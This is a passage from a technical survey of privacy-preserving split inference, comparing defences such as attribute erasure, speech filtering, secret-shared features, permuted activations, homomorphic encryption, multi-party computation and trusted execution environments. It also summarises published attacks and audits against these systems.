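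The evidence for better privacy is weak. Without any defence, the attacker already scored below the floor, so there was little leakage in the test for erasure to remove. When Eid and colleagues switched off all the privacy terms, the attacker's accuracy was 55.3%, the same as with the full system in that comparison. They don't claim that any single component is necessary.

The attack's 54.8% accuracy also understates how much the 128 numbers reveal about sex. A different attacker, who saw only the receiver's prediction about the smile, guessed the sex correctly 57.4% of the time. Someone with the 128 numbers could compute that prediction and make the same guess.

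Protecting the user of a split model would also require erasure on the device, before the features are sent. In this system, the receiver applies *P* after the features arrive, which protects them from anyone who gets them later, but a curious server could skip that step and study the original features. Moving erasure to the device is awkward because the system uses a different *P* for each possible answer and chooses one by first predicting the answer. A device that could predict the answer would no longer need the server. Using one *P* for every answer would avoid this problem but might remove more of what the task needs.

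### What three speech systems hide

Three systems for cloud speech services remove different information before the upload. All of them assume that the service provider is honest but curious.

Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle (2020) designed EDGY to hide how someone sounds. In *Paralinguistic Privacy Protection at the Edge*, they first attached simple classifiers to the output of the speech recogniser DeepSpeech2 and inferred attributes such as sex and emotion with 40% to 99.4% accuracy. EDGY's encoder separates the words from these attributes and from the speaker's identity, and the user can choose what to filter out. The device then sends the filtered representation, or new speech generated from it if the cloud service accepts only audio.

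After filtering, the classifiers' accuracy fell to between 34% and 58%, depending on the attribute. For an attribute with two values, 58% is close to guessing, but 34% could be well above chance for an attribute with many values. Aloufi and colleagues report that the word error rate rose by 5.95%. The filtering took tens of milliseconds.

*SILENCE*, by Cai, Wang and colleagues, is meant to hide a user's words from a service that only needs to know what the user wants, such as setting an alarm. They observed that recognising a word depends on a brief stretch of sound, while the general intent of a command is spread over the whole sentence, so their device blanks out most of the recording. The device learns to keep as few segments as possible while keeping the cloud model's prediction close to the original. The provider then retrains the cloud model on the masked audio.

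On SLURP, a collection of spoken commands, the service still identified the general type of request 81% of the time, less than seven percentage points below its accuracy on complete recordings. The smallest version needed 395 kilobytes of memory and about 0.9 seconds to process four seconds of speech on a microcontroller. SILENCE isn't meant to protect the voice, and the remaining segments are ordinary audio that an attacker could give to a speaker matcher.

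*Privacy-Preserving Edge Speech Understanding with Tiny Foundation Models* (Benazir and Lin, 2025) describes SpeechShield, which hides only names, places, dates and similar details. The device runs the smallest version of Whisper to get a rough transcript with timestamps, and a small classifier marks the sensitive words. The device covers those moments with white noise rather than silence, because silence tended to make the cloud's recogniser invent text or stop early. It then sends the recording to a large version of Whisper and fills the gaps in the returned transcript with its own guesses.

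Using less than 100 megabytes of memory, the device filtered out about 83% of the sensitive details, so roughly one in six still reached the cloud. Benazir and Lin state that their system doesn't protect the voice.

| System | What it tries to hide from the provider | What the provider still receives |
|---|---|---|
| EDGY | Sex, emotion and speaker identity | The words |
| SILENCE | The words, including names | Enough sound to infer the type of request, including some of the voice |
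| SpeechShield | Names, places, dates and similar details | All other words and the voice |

Only EDGY addresses the privacy risk that ESRT's developers originally emphasised. SILENCE couldn't be used for translation, which needs nearly every word. With SpeechShield, the device would have to translate the hidden names itself and insert them in the right places, which is harder than filling gaps in a transcript.

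### Retraining the attacker

An attack trained on ordinary data may fail only because the defended data is unfamiliar. When Cai and colleagues gave masked recordings to an ordinary version of Whisper, it got 78.6% of the words wrong, compared with 14.7% for complete recordings. They then assumed that some malicious users shared their own recordings together with the masked versions. Training Whisper on these pairs lowered its error rate to 67.3%. The retrained attacker still got 64.3% of the sensitive details wrong, but it recovered the remaining third or so.

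An attacker facing a defence that adds random noise should train on many tensors with fresh noise, since a server could generate any number of them. The attacker should also have more capacity than any classifier used to train the defence. Eid and colleagues tested a larger attack network trained for ten times as long. On the face photos, attack accuracy rose slightly against the undefended encoder, from 56.4% to 57.2%, but fell from 55.2% to 53.5% against their own system. A stronger attacker shouldn't do worse, which is a good reason to follow Politis and Pappas and report the highest leakage among all the attacks.

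### Keeping people separate

A test should use people who are not in the training data, because overlap can distort the result in either direction. An attacker may recognise a face or voice from training and infer the person's sex from their identity, which makes the attribute look easier to infer than it would be for a stranger. But an encoder trained to hide 251 speakers may protect only those speakers, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

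Randomly dividing a collection by recording or photo doesn't solve this. The face collection that Eid and colleagues used has about 20 photos of each of roughly 10,177 people, so a random division puts many of the same people on both sides. When they separated the people and retrained the system, the attacker's accuracy was 55.7% instead of 54.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. The problem was therefore minor in this case, but they needed the second test to find that out.

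### Choosing an attribute that can leak

A test can show that a defence hides a private attribute only if the undefended tensor reveals it. In the speech test by Eid and colleagues, the receiver had to identify which of 35 keywords was spoken. The private attribute was the speaker's group, one of ten to which they assigned 2,618 speaker identifiers using a hash, a fixed but arbitrary formula. The groups were unrelated to how people sounded, so an attacker could have inferred a speaker's group only by recognising the individual speaker and remembering their group.

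The attacker's accuracy was 10.8% on the undefended encoder and 10.9% with erasure during training, both below the label-only floor of 12.7%. The attack had already failed without the defence, so the second figure is not evidence that erasure hid the speakers. Eid and colleagues recognised this and attributed the result to the choice of attribute.

They then grouped the speakers by the average spectrum of their speech. A classifier given the original sound features identified the new groups 56.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for always choosing the largest group, so the attribute was now clearly detectable in the audio. But the attacker reached only 23.3% on the undefended encoder and 22.6% with the defence, so this attack again recovered nothing from the encoder. The defence lowered keyword accuracy from 93.1% to 91.3% without any measurable gain in privacy.

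The attack therefore has to work on the undefended tensor, not just on the original sound. If a speaker matcher's EER on ordinary ESRT tensors were already near 50%, a similar EER after adding noise would not show whether the noise protects the speaker's identity.

### Comparing defences

Results from different studies can rarely be ranked against each other. ActInv's precision on prompts, the pixel error for InfoDecom and Whisper's word error rate for SILENCE measure different things, and the attackers start with different knowledge. Even within Fan and Wang's study, the figures for Qwen3-30B aren't directly comparable with those for the smaller models, because its average grade covers only accuracy and completeness.

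The comparison between PriPert and plain noise is fairer because both were tested with the same attack, prompts and grading, and the answers were almost equally good. A defence can always improve its privacy score by damaging the tensor, so a tester should measure utility on the same altered tensors that the attacker receives. For ESRT, a useful report would plot the speaker matcher's EER against the COMET translation score at several noise levels, with a newly trained matcher for each level.

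## Encryption, secure hardware and several servers

Adding noise or erasing attributes limits what the server's operator can learn from a tensor, but the tensor stays readable because an ordinary model can't run on it otherwise. Other defences try to keep any single operator from having a readable tensor by dividing it among several servers, shuffling or encrypting it, or processing it inside hardware that the operator can't inspect.

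### Dividing the features among servers

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Split to Share*, describe PrivDFS, which classifies images with the help of several servers:

1. The device runs a single convolutional layer.
2. It blurs the activations slightly, mixes and shuffles them, adds Gaussian noise, cuts them into patches and spreads the patches over three shares.
3. Each server runs its own ResNet-18 on one share and returns a partial result.
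4. A small network on the device combines the partial results into a prediction, which no server sees.

PrivDFS shares are weaker than the ones Bayerl and colleagues used for voiceprints, where a single share reveals nothing about the original number. A PrivDFS share still contains part of the picture, and Liu and colleagues don't claim a mathematical guarantee.

To test the shares, they trained an image generator to reconstruct photos from them. The attacker could query the device's encoder but had only photos from a similar collection. A higher SSIM means a closer reconstruction.

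| System | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: SSIM | CelebA faces: accuracy | CelebA faces: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split inference | 96.8% | 0.952 | 91.3% | 0.840 |
| Learned noise (Shredder) | 92.4% | 0.782 | 90.8% | 0.615 |
| Features divided at random, one of three shares | 94.3% | 0.888 | 91.3% | 0.710 |
| PrivDFS, one of three shares | 92.5% | 0.432 | 90.8% | 0.129 |
| PrivDFS, three of six shares | 92.4% | 0.436 | 90.7% | 0.134 |

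PrivDFS protected the photos much better than learned noise at about the same accuracy. It also required only about 2.9 million operations on the device per CIFAR-10 photo, while ordinary split inference required 206.7 million to reach a similar SSIM because the device had to run most of the network.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by more than four percentage points, although Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that there is no loss. Nearly all of the drop came from the step that rearranges patches. Without it, accuracy was 96.4% but the SSIM rose to 0.909, so this step also provides most of the privacy.

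An attacker with unlimited photos of the right kind can recover more from the shares. As a defence, Liu and colleagues propose giving users different secret keys that determine the mixing and shuffling. An attack trained with the wrong key reached an SSIM of only 0.19, compared with 0.77 for one trained with the user's key. Supporting 16 keys reduced accuracy to 85.0%, and an attacker who obtained all 16 would only have to train 16 networks.

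The defence also depends on the servers not pooling their shares. Liu and colleagues assume that an attacker controls fewer than half of them, and they tested nothing above half. Servers that pooled every share would have all the features the device uses for its prediction, and could train a reconstruction network on them. A translation company that runs all the servers, or a cloud provider that can inspect them all, could pool the shares itself. PrivDFS also works only for classification at present, so it couldn't replace ESRT's design.

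### Shuffled activations

Shuffling is cheaper because one server can do all the work. In the *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (2023), or STIP, the user picks a secret permutation *π*, a fixed way of reordering the numbers in each row of the tensor. The model's owner rearranges the weights to match and gives them to the company that runs the model. For a layer with weights *W*,

(*xπ*)(*π*ᵀ*W*) = *xW*

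so the server gets the right result from the shuffled input *xπ*. Steps that treat each number separately, such as activation functions, also work on shuffled data.

The protection looks strong because nobody could try every permutation. A row of 4,096 numbers, the width of Mistral 7B, has about 10^13,019 of them. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025) notes that several systems based their security on this argument.

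However, an attacker can identify the tokens without finding the permutation. Suppose a token's hidden state is (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) and the server receives (0.8, 0.3, −1.2). Sorting either one gives (−1.2, 0.3, 0.8). An attacker with the device's weights can compute the hidden state for each token in the vocabulary, sort its values and compare them with the sorted values the server received. After finding the first token, they can move on to the second, as SipIt does with unshuffled tensors.

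The values in a hidden state are so specific that the set alone can identify the token, even after shuffling. The STIP paper recognizes that shuffling preserves this set, but argues that the weakness matters for words and not for activations.

Developers turned to shuffling hidden states because fully cryptographic methods were too slow for modern language models, according to Pal, Choi and colleagues in *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*. In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts almost perfectly from the unshuffled hidden states of several public models. They then broke the shuffled versions.

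Earlier tests had missed the problem partly because they assumed weak attackers. *CENTAUR* (2024) reports that its shuffling resisted existing reconstruction attacks, but some of those tests assumed what VoicePrivacy would call an "ignorant" attacker, one who couldn't tell that the data had been shuffled.

*When Shuffling Fails* (2026) extends the attack to shuffled key-value caches, which hold a server's results for earlier tokens. The attack recovered every token from 3,000 prompts across 13 model configurations, but not their order. A language model could then arrange the tokens well enough to restore much of the meaning. Changing the secret values that disguised the cache cut recovery to 0.4%, but recalibrating the attack brought it back to 100%.

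Developers still disagree about which of these systems are safe. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) says that STIP is not secure for open-source models but that PermLLM, which combines shuffling with cryptography, is. The 2025 attack targeted systems that show the server shuffled hidden states, so a developer should test PermLLM against it before relying on that claim. Thomas and Zahran's team proposed a different defence in *Cascade*, which divides a prompt's tokens among several computers. Like PrivDFS, it relies on the computers not pooling what they receive.

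### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. In a toy version, the user's secret key is 1,001, and the user hides a number by adding a random multiple of the key. The number 3 might become 7,010 (3 + 7 × 1,001), and 4 might become 5,009. The server multiplies these to get 35,113,090. The user divides that by 1,001, and the remainder is 12, the product of 3 and 4. Real schemes also add a small random error to each encrypted number, because the toy version is easy to break. The error grows with every multiplication, so the server has to run a computationally heavy refreshing step before the error spoils the result. The server also has to replace functions such as softmax with approximations built from additions and multiplications.

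Homomorphic encryption is very slow. The THOR system (Moon et al., 2025) took about ten minutes on one GPU to run BERT-base, a model with only 110 million parameters, on a single input. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the technique as too immature for AI inference at the scale and speed that services need. *OpenPcc* (2026) calls the overhead of cryptographic methods impractical for large language models.

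Secure multi-party computation divides every number into random shares held by different parties, who calculate together without seeing the numbers. They can add two numbers by adding their shares, but multiplication takes more work. To multiply *x* and *y*, the parties need shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product, which a helper can prepare in advance. They reveal only *x* − *a* and *y* − *b*, which look random, and use

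*xy* = *ab* + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*y* − *b*)*a* + (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*)

With *x* = 6, *y* = 7, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, this gives 6 + 12 + 8 + 16 = 42. Each party calculates its share of the result from its own shares of *a*, *b* and *ab*.

Every such multiplication requires the parties to exchange data, and functions like softmax need many exchanges in a row. If one token took 1,000 successive exchanges over a connection with an 80-millisecond round trip, the parties would spend 80 seconds waiting for data. PUMA, a three-party system from 2023, took about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model.

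*PermLLM* (2024) reduced this to about three seconds per token with a 6-billion-parameter model by doing some steps on shuffled data, but later attacks raise doubts about whether shuffling protects the data. Cunningham's split system produced 8 to 9 tokens a second, roughly 25 times as fast, though on different hardware and a different network.

Both methods can hide the output as well as the input. With homomorphic encryption, only the user has the key to decrypt the result. With multi-party computation, the parties can send their shares of the result only to the user's device. Like PrivDFS, multi-party computation is vulnerable if the parties cooperate, but if they don't, its shares reveal nothing, whereas PrivDFS shares reveal part of the image.

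Encrypted data can also become readable later if someone finds a flaw in the encryption. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a December 2026 warning from the US National Security Agency that recent discoveries affect some cryptographic systems in use. Better algorithms are already available, according to *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026).

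### Secure hardware and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor. The hardware encrypts the TEE's memory and keeps the rest of the machine, including the operating system, from accessing it. Code inside the TEE works on unencrypted numbers, so it runs at close to normal speed.

Users also need to know that their data is going to a real TEE running the expected program. They can check this through attestation:

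1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the code in the TEE.
2. It signs the fingerprint, together with the TEE's public encryption key, using a secret key built into the hardware.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one published for the approved code.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it.

The signature has to cover the encryption key, or an operator could show the user a genuine certificate but supply its own key and read the prompt. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes this link between certificate and key, which a separate attestation service checks before the user sends any data. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a Stanford prototype that also generates a new key for each session.

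Large models need GPUs, so the protection has to extend beyond the CPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe GPUs that decrypt data only in their own memory and turn off debugging tools that could expose it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that this protection reduced throughput by 4% to 8% on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. On CPUs, protection reduced throughput by under 10% and increased delay by up to 20%.

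Cunningham argues for split inference partly by claiming that homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation and TEEs often slow transformers by a factor of 100 to 1,000. These measurements show that TEEs don't slow them that much.

*SecureInfer* (2025) divides a language model between a TEE and an unprotected GPU. The TEE runs the small adapters added by fine-tuning and the attention projections, which prepare each token's vector for the attention step. The GPU does the heavier calculations. This division had 3.7 times the throughput of running everything in the TEE and 2.06 times the delay of using the GPU alone.

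SecureInfer was designed to stop people from copying a model that runs on an edge device. Its evaluation covers model theft and doesn't show how much the GPU's owner could learn about a user. When a model is divided between a TEE and a GPU, an owner who can read the activations on the GPU is in the same position as the server in split inference. For linear steps, the TEE can hide the activations *x* by adding a random vector *r* before sending them to the GPU. The GPU computes *W*(*x* + *r*), and the TEE subtracts the precomputed *Wr* to get *Wx*.

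Users of TEEs still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes TEEs as separating the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it. Physical access is a particular problem because the operator owns the machines. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to read data travelling to a server's memory modules. They extracted keys that would let an attacker forge certificates.

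### Commercial private inference

Apple's Private Cloud Compute was an early service of this kind, and several AI companies have since built or announced others. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes Meta's private AI chat, which runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs with TEE support and accepts only text. Meta designed the chat so that its own administrators can't read conversations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'* that Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, runs a chatbot called Confer, whose conversations only the user can read.

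OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers in November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and responses stay encrypted outside isolated, attested hardware. A separate OpenAI system looks for misuse across related requests. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), staff receive the category and severity of an alert but not the customer's content. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review.

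Anthropic takes a different approach in a service for businesses. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the service stores data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys and sends automated monitoring alerts directly to the customer. This limits who can read stored data. Hiding a prompt while the model processes it is a separate problem.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that outside auditors found several serious flaws that compromised the service's privacy before its launch. Meta fixed them all. The auditors warn that attackers may be able to exploit any input that the attestation leaves out or the code fails to check.

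The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doubts that TEEs make AI features safe for private messaging. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) contrast the companies' assurances about TEEs with the mathematical guarantees of end-to-end encryption. They are less worried about AI features that run entirely on the user's device.

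Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes two breaches. At Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference, attackers used a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE to breach a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the TEE was working, but the program inside had an administrative function with no password. In November 2026, an attacker used a second flaw to reach that function and run malicious code.

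Venice's app sends the key for encrypting the answer in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrites every time. An insider could therefore substitute another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed this flaw. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these three services, and of no bug bounty that covers them.

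The NEAR AI case shows the limits of attestation. A certificate can prove that the server runs the published code, but somebody still has to find the mistakes in that code.

### When splitting the model is unnecessary

All the options below leave the size and timing of messages visible unless the developer also pads and delays them. The figures come from different models and tests, so they give only a rough idea of overhead.

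| Option | Who or what the user must trust | What else may leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivDFS | Most servers not to pool their shares | Part of the image, from each share | Accuracy down from 96.8% to 92.5% on CIFAR-10; several server models |
| Shuffling | That the operator lacks the device's weights | The prompt, if the operator has them; the output, if the operator can undo the last step | Little extra computation |
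| Homomorphic encryption | The encryption and the device's software | Nothing from the tensor or output, if the encryption holds | About ten minutes for one input to BERT-base |
| Multi-party computation | The parties not to cooperate | Nothing from one party's shares; hybrids with shuffling reveal more | From about three seconds to five minutes per token |
| TEE | The chip's manufacturer, the attested code and the people who check it | Logs, safety alerts and anything exposed by a flaw | 4% to 8% of throughput on an H100 GPU |

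A user who trusts a service's TEE doesn't need split inference for privacy. The device can encrypt the whole recording or prompt and send it to the TEE, so the operator can't read the input, the activations or the output. Split inference alone can't give ESRT's users this much protection, because their transcripts are readable on the server. Using the TEE wouldn't require the device to send more data, since a recording compressed as it would be for an internet call is no larger than ESRT's tensor.

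Splitting the model could still limit the damage if the TEE failed, because the attacker would get a tensor instead of a recording. But with a public model like ESRT-4B, the attacker could obtain the transcript anyway, so the split would at best protect the voice.

Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation hide the input even without a split, but splitting can reduce their overhead. Each layer the device runs on ordinary numbers is one fewer for the servers to run on encrypted or secret-shared numbers. PrivDFS, however, needs a split because the device has to compute the features before it can divide them.
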